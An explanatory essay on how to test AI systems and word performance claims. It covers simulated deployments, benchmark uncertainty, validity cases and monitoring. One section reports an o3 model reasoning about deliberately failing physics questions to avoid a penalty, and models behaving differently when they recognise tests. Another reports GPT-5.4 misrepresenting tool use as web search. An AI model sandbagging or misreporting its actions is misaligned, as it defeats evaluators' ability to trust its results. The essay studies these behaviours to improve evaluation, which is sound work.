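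These percentages depend on the mix of questions the researchers chose, which was 80 general questions, 70 about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts, and 22 that contained a false assumption. They are not error rates for lawyers' everyday questions, and a firm that asks mostly about recent changes should expect a different average. For a rate of 17%, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products appear to have changed since then. The study disproved a claim that the tools never hallucinate, but a buyer in late 2026 needs a test of the current version.

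### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. It has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models' work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as the staff do. Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks in the first round, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The top two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

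In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for the two successor models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch's work and Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

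One reason for such a difference is that an index can give equal scores to models with different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found this in the earlier versions. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software engineering. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for them. Planning a research project is hard to grade automatically, so it probably has little weight in an index.

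A gap based on so few tasks is imprecise. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 11 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 20/√11, or about 6 points, so the 95% margin on a 17-point gap is about 12 points. The gap would probably be real, but it could be anywhere from about 5 to 29 points. It was also measured on Epoch's work, and another employer could find the opposite ranking.

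### Simulating a deployment before release

Epoch had to write tasks and grade them by hand. A company that already has a model in use can sample real requests instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this to predict how often a new model would misbehave. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep everything up to each chosen message and delete what followed.
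2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

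This is similar to testing a risk model on a random sample of Hospital B's own patients. It is easier in one respect, because the grader can judge a reply at once instead of waiting a year for an outcome. But the sample comes from people who were using the old model, so the forecast assumes that they will ask the new one for much the same things.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about using a tool. For the last release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

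They first tested how well the simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For forbidden content, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before. The usual test does not measure the other behaviours, so they could not be included in this comparison. Across all the behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes.

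The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. That is useful for distinguishing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations from one that occurs once in a million, but less useful if a company must keep a rate below a strict limit. If the limit is 10 cases per 100,000 conversations and the forecast is 5, the real rate could be 15 if the forecast is off by a factor of 3.

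The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers then repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4 itself. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from a change in what people asked. With perfectly realistic software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

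The simulation also failed to beat the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

| Change in the real rate | Behaviours | Simulation closer than "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 11 | 8 |
| By less than that | 9 | 3 |

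When little changes, a forecast of no change is almost right by definition, and any flaw in the simulation makes the simulation look worse by comparison. But a company can never use that forecast to learn in advance that a new model will be worse. I would use the simulation mainly to find behaviours that may have changed a lot, and would not treat its rates as precise.

The result covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out business accounts, software developers' direct use of the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The forecast and the later check also relied on the same kind of automated grader. If the grader misses a certain form of deception, neither the forecast nor the check will count it, and the forecast will still seem accurate.

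Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model delete real files would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A third model then saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the simulator lacked these resources, the third model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

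Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can run a weaker version of the test with public ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64% of the time, the test still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often.

### When a model can recognise a test

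Real prompts also make a test harder to detect. A language model can often detect a test from the wording of a prompt and then respond differently, a problem that matters little for a risk model. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, included a plan to get physics questions wrong on purpose because a high score might lead to a penalty.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of conversations that look real and 0.1% of those that look like tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its measured rate will be

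0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 4.8%,

or about 32 times as high.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the records from real conversations. It recognised the tests from simple clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in solution.py.

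They also looked for signs of test awareness in the model's written reasoning. In tests of whether a model would deceive people or cheat, 62% to 76% of records contained reasoning about how someone would judge the work, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, this rate and the two other measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The simulations used prompts from real users, so they contained few of the usual clues that the model was being tested.

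A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. However, a grader judged more often in the tests for deception and cheating than in the simulations that reasoning about being tested had affected the model's decisions. The remaining risk is greatest for agents, because an unrealistic reply from a simulated tool could reveal halfway through a task that it is a test.

### No failures in 520 prompts

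A simulated deployment can only find failures that occur in its sample. Even in a sample of a million conversations, a failure that happens once in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Developers therefore also write prompts that ask directly for something harmful, and often report that the model refused them all.

Such a result does set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out with 95% confidence:

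p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A service that received a million such requests a day could still answer about 5,700 of them harmfully.

The limit is higher if many prompts are variations on the same few templates, because the model is likely to treat them alike. Kaur gives the usual correction:

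effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 2%.

The limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested. To see how much these differed from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On one measure of wording and one of meaning, benchmark prompts were on average more than three times as similar to each other as to real requests.

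The benchmarks may still be a good guide to deliberate attacks. Their prompts were meant to differ from ordinary conversation, and the real requests that Kaur used were mostly ordinary. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can check how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Kaur argues, against critics who conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, that they provide strong evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones. Kaur says a developer can work out how strong the evidence will be before running the test, by comparing two possible failure rates and calculating how much more likely a clean result is under the lower one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and a single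 failure would be stronger evidence than a clean result.

| Claim after no failures | Prompts needed for a rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rate this high would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A clean result is 10 times as likely at half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

AdvBench is large enough for both claims in the first column but for neither claim in the other columns. I think this is a good answer to the critics on sample size. It does not solve the problem of test recognition or show that the prompts match real attacks, and Kaur treats both as separate requirements.

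For rare failures, a better search can help more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful instructions from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail on an acceptable model as on an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. The whole effort counts as one trial, even if the experts try hundreds of prompts, because each attempt depends on the last. The team must also measure its success rate on a model known to be unsafe, and companies rarely report that rate.

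Training a model on cases that resemble a test can also make the test less informative, because the model may learn to handle those cases and little else. In experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) found that training directly on cases like those in one test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

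Other training carried over much better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting. A developer who wants to know whether safety training has worked should therefore keep some tests that differ from the training cases in more than wording.

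### The value of untested tasks

People value general models largely because the models can do things nobody has tested. A company that used a model only for tasks in its test set would lose much of the benefit, and by the time it had tested a new task, the need might have passed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. It would be strange to ignore such broad ability just because a task is new.

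This is a good reason to try a model on new tasks, but it does not provide a success rate for them. Success on many varied tasks makes success on another more likely, as with the risk model that worked at twenty hospitals. The argument is strongest when the new task resembles the tested ones in the ways that matter, but benchmarks contain too many tasks that are easy to grade. Mollick also finds that Fable 5.2 remains well behind people in some parts of many tasks. These gaps no longer come mainly from simple errors, so they are harder to describe and therefore harder for users to anticipate.

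*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company tests its model for both familiar and new tasks. The model serves more than 200 internal applications and answers 116 million requests a month. Staff create and retire many small applications before they get enough traffic for a reliable test. The company therefore tests the model on general benchmarks as well as a sample of its own requests, so that it can detect when an improvement on common tasks damages other abilities.

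Such damage occurred in one experiment, where extra tool-use training raised the model's score on a Russian tool-use benchmark from 58 to 67 but lowered its score on the company's own requests from 66 to 63.

A purely random sample of requests matched the company's traffic almost perfectly but contained many near-copies, because applications reuse the same templates. The researchers therefore gave each template a number of test cases proportional to the square root of its use, so a template that is 100 times as common gets only 10 times as many. This covers more kinds of request, but the unweighted average no longer describes performance on typical traffic. The company would have to weight the results by real use, as Hospital B would after sampling equal numbers from each age band.

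A new task also needs more testing when users can't easily check the answers. A programmer can run a short piece of code to see whether it works, so an untested use may waste only a few minutes. A lawyer can check a citation by reading the case, but has to do so every time. Participants in the health trial often couldn't tell which of the model's suggestions were right, so a chatbot for patients needs to be tested with patients before release, however well the model does on other tasks.

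## Writing the performance claim and keeping it current

After testing a model, the developer has to describe the result in a few sentences for a brochure, a contract or a regulator. "The model is 89.6% accurate" is a true report of the Hospital A test, but it leaves out nearly everything a buyer needs. A useful claim names:

- the system and its version
- the population
- the conditions of use, including the equipment and the staff's role
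- the period
- the measure and the result
- the statistical uncertainty
- the results for important subgroups
- the main conditions that nobody tested

### The claim for Hospital A

With these details, the company's claim becomes:

> For 89.6% of patients (95% confidence interval 88.3% to 90.9%), version 1.0 of the model correctly predicted whether they would develop the illness within a year. We ran it on stored records from 2023 and 2024 for 2,000 patients aged 40 to 79 at Hospital A, a large city hospital. All had complete blood tests from one make of analyser, and two specialists judged the outcomes. Accuracy was 92% at ages 40 to 64 (90.7% to 93.3%) and 80% at ages 65 to 79 (76.1% to 83.9%). We have not tested the model on patients aged 80 or over, on patients with missing blood tests, at other hospitals, or with staff who could see its predictions.

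The last sentence could list conditions endlessly, so the company should include only those that buyers are likely to encounter and that could plausibly change the result.

The company should also add the share of patients who became ill, because accuracy means little without a baseline. If one patient in ten became ill, a program that always predicted "no illness" would be 90% accurate, slightly better than the model, but would never find an ill patient. The claim should therefore give the model's sensitivity too.

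### The claim for a buyer at Hospital B

Hospital B wants to use version 1.2 on a different mix of patients. Before any local test, the company can offer only a conditional estimate, which it gets by reweighting the Hospital A results:

> Nobody has tested version 1.2 at Hospital B. If it is as accurate in each age band there as version 1.0 was at Hospital A, it will be correct for 84.5% of Hospital B's patients aged 40 to 79 (95% confidence interval 82.0% to 87.0%). We have no estimate for patients aged 80 or over, who are a fifth of the total, and the software will not show a score for them. The estimate does not account for Hospital B's different blood analyser, missing blood tests, billing codes or use of alerts.

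The condition belongs in the same sentence as the 84.5% estimate. Most readers would miss it in a footnote and mistake the estimate for a test result.

A local test would allow a simpler claim. Suppose Hospital B measured the accuracies of 88%, 74% and 60% in its three age bands by running version 1.2 on the past records of 385 patients from each band. The hospital could then report that the model was right about 75.4% of its patients (72.8% to 78.0%), followed by the three subgroup results. This claim doesn't depend on any similarity between the hospitals. The main thing left untested would be how staff respond to the alerts.

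### Three common overstatements

| Evidence | Overstatement | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test on 2,000 patients at Hospital A | "Clinically validated for adults" | Tested on stored records of patients aged 40 to 79 at one hospital |
| A hiring model predicts which employees stay for a year | "Identifies diligent applicants" | Predicts one-year retention among people hired under the old recruitment process |
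| In a trial, doctors who used AI summaries spent less time on paperwork | "Safe, efficient summaries" | Reduced paperwork time in the trial, which did not measure errors or later care |

The hiring and summary examples come from Mukundan and colleagues. In the hiring example, the employer measured retention but presented the result as a prediction of diligence. How long people stay also depends on their working conditions and on what other jobs are available, so an accurate forecast of retention provides little evidence about diligence. The test also covered only people the employer had hired, so it provides no direct evidence about the applicants the employer used to reject.

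The summary example uses evidence of one benefit to claim another. In a study of 100 emergency visits, cited by Mukundan and colleagues, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out clinically relevant information, although the average potential harm was low. A trial that measured only time would have missed these errors. Similarly, a trial in which doctors diagnose patients better with an AI system's help does not show that the system can work alone, because the doctors may have corrected its mistakes.

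### What laws and guides require

The EU's AI Act is binding law. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 covers the data, Article 13 covers the information for buyers, and Article 15 covers accuracy. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance. In its general framework for managing AI risks, NIST (2023) recommends that accuracy figures always come with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. *Measure*, part of an online companion to the framework, breaks this into numbered outcomes with suggested actions. NIST is now revising the framework.

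NIST's draft guide to language model benchmarks, AI 800-2, is also voluntary. NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and does not appear to have published a final version. The draft includes a practice called "Report Qualified Claims", according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

Medical device regulators, including those of the United States, Canada and the UK, have agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice. The principles are guidance, but the device laws these regulators enforce are binding. Medical researchers use TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist, to report prediction models, and PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool, to assess other people's.

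| Document | Status | Main requirement for a performance claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, not yet applicable | Training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, not yet applicable | Instructions that give the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, results for particular groups |
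| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | An appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, declared in the instructions |
| NIST Measure 2.3 | Voluntary | Performance demonstrated for "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" |
| NIST Measure 2.5 | Voluntary | Documented limits on "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed" |
| Draft NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Qualified claims with stated uncertainty |
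| Good machine learning practice | Regulators' guidance | Data that represent the intended patients, tests in clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist | Results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and any differences between the development and evaluation data |
| PROBAST+AI | Assessment tool | A judgement of the study's risk of bias and of whether its patients, inputs and outcome fit the reader's question |

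The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028. The company's risk model would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

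These documents agree on most of what a claim should disclose, but none sets a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" or for "similar" test conditions, so the hardest judgement is left to the reader. NAAIMES (2026), international guidance on automated evaluations, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. In August, NIST published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), that an organisation can use to build an assessment around its own goals. This should help with the test, but the organisation must still decide how to word the claim.

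NIST recently launched a programme that tests companies' models on unseen data. It set a good example by warning readers not to overinterpret the early results, because the first version includes few data sets and tasks (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

### Evaluation Cards

Buyers of language models often can't tell what a published score refers to. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a public tool that gathers scattered test results into standard records. The tool gives every score a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection that combines several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported in a collection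 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The tool then adds four signals that show whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other reports. Software fills in most of the record from existing databases. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because earlier checklists took a lot of work, duplicated what developers had already written, and never became widely used.

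They applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, results came from only one party, so nobody could check them against another party's report. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

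A score can be correct even when a setting is missing, and some of the gaps may come from the databases rather than the original reports. The disagreements are more worrying, because a buyer who sees only one report can't tell whether another tester would get a similar score. Even a complete card only describes a test, so someone still has to decide which uses the test supports.

### The Validity Case

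Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case for that decision. An institution that wants to rely on a system for an important decision first states the exact claim behind it. The institution then explains what the outputs mean, what else could account for the results, why the evidence applies to the people and setting in question, and who can suspend the system. An assessor reaches one of four findings, each with its own consequence. The last column applies these findings to Hospital B.

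| Finding | Consequence | Example at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | Staff call high-risk patients "frail", which the model never measured |
| The claim is meaningful but lacks evidence | Collect evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on it | Risk scores for patients aged 80 or over before a local test |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with restrictions and monitoring | Alerts for patients aged 40 to 79 after a good local test |
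| The evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption | Suspend the use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | The new analyser's readings turn out to have distorted the scores |

This goes further than a reporting checklist because weak evidence changes what the hospital may do, so it isn't enough for a hospital to disclose that it never tested the oldest patients. The assessor also shouldn't average the answers into one score, because strong evidence about the blood tests would then hide the lack of any evidence about an age group.

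The Validity Case is still a proposal. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach the same findings or whether using it would improve decisions. They warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. A hospital that wants to buy the model could fill in every field persuasively, so the assessor needs enough independence and medical knowledge to reject the case.

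### What narrow claims cost

Careful claims have disadvantages. A company that lists its untested conditions may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't, and hospitals may wait years for a useful tool. Staff may tire of long lists of caveats and ignore all of them, including the one that matters. Excluding untested groups can also be unfair. People aged 80 or over might benefit most from an early warning but would get none because the developer left them out of its test.

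A narrow claim describes the evidence, but it does not have to forbid every other use. Mukundan and colleagues recommend comparing the system with the practical alternatives, which deserve the same scrutiny. If doctors at Hospital B miss most of the illness in their oldest patients, even a mediocre model could help. Weak evidence may also be enough if an alert only leads to an extra blood test.

Software can replace many of the caveats. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a restriction recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use the output. If the program shows no score for patients aged 80 or over, nurses don't have to remember the age limit. The full claim can stay in the documentation for those who choose and audit the system.

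The best reply to the unfairness objection is staged release with data collection. Mukundan and colleagues would let regulators authorise a controlled evaluation separately, without allowing the institution to base disputed decisions on it. Hospital B could proceed like this:

1. Run the model on every patient, including the oldest, without showing anyone the scores.
2. Turn on alerts for the age bands where past records show that the model meets a standard chosen in advance.
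3. Keep recording hidden scores for the other patients until enough of their outcomes are known.
4. Extend the alerts to those patients, change the model, or drop the plan.

Hospital B sees about 2,000 patients aged 80 or over each year, so it would take about ten weeks to see the 385 it needs for a margin of 5 points, and another year to learn their outcomes. Testing this group would therefore take about 14 months, or less if the hospital's past records are good enough. The plan needs a deadline and a budget for step 3. Without them, a group can easily remain "not yet tested" permanently, especially if it is small and brings in little revenue.

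The hospital can't learn how staff will respond to alerts while the scores are hidden. It should first turn alerts on in a few wards and check what nurses do, because ignored alerts help nobody and too many false alarms can take time away from other patients.

### Monitoring after release

A performance claim about 2023 and 2024 becomes a larger extrapolation with each year the system stays in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report (AI 800-4), describes the difficulties of checking deployed systems. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers and focuses on generative AI. Practitioners agreed that monitoring is necessary, but proven methods and even a common vocabulary are only beginning to emerge. The difficulties include detecting gradual changes, combining logs from software that runs in many places, and measuring how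 people and AI systems influence each other. Companies also share little information about their data, model components and incidents. It is still an open question who should monitor, how often, and how much of the work to automate.

The report describes problems more than solutions, but Hospital B's case is simpler than most because its model has a fixed list of inputs and an outcome that eventually becomes known.

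**Logging use outside the tested range.** NIST recommends recording the inputs and the system's configuration whenever someone tries to use a system outside its defined range, and deciding in advance how to respond. The response might be to have a person review the case or to warn users that the system is outside its limits. At Hospital B, the program would record each request for a score for a patient aged 80 or over. The hospital could use the log to see how often staff want scores for this group, and could follow up those patients to collect the missing evidence.

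**Repeating the comparison.** The tests that compared Hospital A's records with Hospital B's can also compare this month's patients with those in the local test. The hospital should compare missing values, the share of patients in each age band and the number of alerts. These checks give results within weeks and can expose a faulty analyser or a new referral pattern, but they can't detect concept shift.

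**Obtaining delayed outcomes.** Each outcome takes a year, so accuracy measured in January 2029 is for patients from January 2028. The alerts can also distort the outcomes. Patients with an alert may get more tests, so doctors find more illness among them, while treatment may prevent illness that the model correctly predicted. Hospital B can reduce the effect of extra testing by checking the outcomes of a random sample of patients equally carefully, whether or not they had an alert. The effect of treatment is harder to address without withholding alerts from some patients, which the hospital might find unethical. The hidden scores from before the alerts provide a baseline without either effect.

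### Deciding in advance when to re-test or withdraw

After a year of use, staff may depend on the model and the company may depend on the income, so both will be tempted to explain away a bad result. They should therefore agree on the triggers before release. The Box Commons noted a lack of guidance on this in the draft of NIST AI 800-2. Hospital B's triggers might look like this for patients under 80:

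| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, another blood analyser or a new definition of the illness | Re-test before using the scores again |
| Twice as many missing blood results as in the local test | Find the cause and check accuracy for the affected patients |
| Accuracy below 75% in a quarterly sample of 400 patients | Check the outcomes of all of that quarter's patients |
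| Accuracy below 75% among all of that quarter's patients, or serious harm traced to the software | Turn off the alerts and investigate |

The accuracy trigger has to balance false alarms against missed declines. In the local test, accuracy for patients under 80 was about 79%. If it stays there, a random sample of 400 has about a 2.5% chance of falling below 75% and triggering a false alarm. Over three years of quarterly samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, so an alarm should lead to a larger check, not immediate withdrawal. If true accuracy falls to 74%, the chance of at least one alarm is 68% in one sample and 90% across two. If it falls to 70%, almost every sample will trigger an alarm.

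If a wrong prediction could kill someone, the hospital should reverse the burden of proof and keep the model on only while the data show that its accuracy is above 75%. With samples of 400, the hospital would suspend the model whenever measured accuracy was below about 79%, the lowest result whose 95% interval stays above 75%. A model whose true accuracy was still 79% would fail this check about half the time, so the hospital would need larger samples to make the rule practical.

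### Who is responsible

Mukundan and colleagues divide the work according to what each party can know. The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it fails. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to show that this evidence applies locally and justify the decisions it bases on the output. In the example, the company would describe its test, warn customers about new versions and pool failure reports from all its hospitals. Hospital B would enforce the age limit, keep the logs, collect outcomes and turn off the alerts when a trigger requires it.

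The AI Act will make part of this division binding for high-risk systems. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must maintain a system and a plan for monitoring their products after release. The European Commission no longer has to impose a template for the plan, but must publish guidance that includes one by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and report serious problems.

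In the United States, the division of responsibility is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" (SI), the government's new term for AI, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that is done, a buyer should use the contract to specify who pays for establishing outcomes, how much notice the company gives before changing the model, which records each side can see, and who has the authority to turn the system off.
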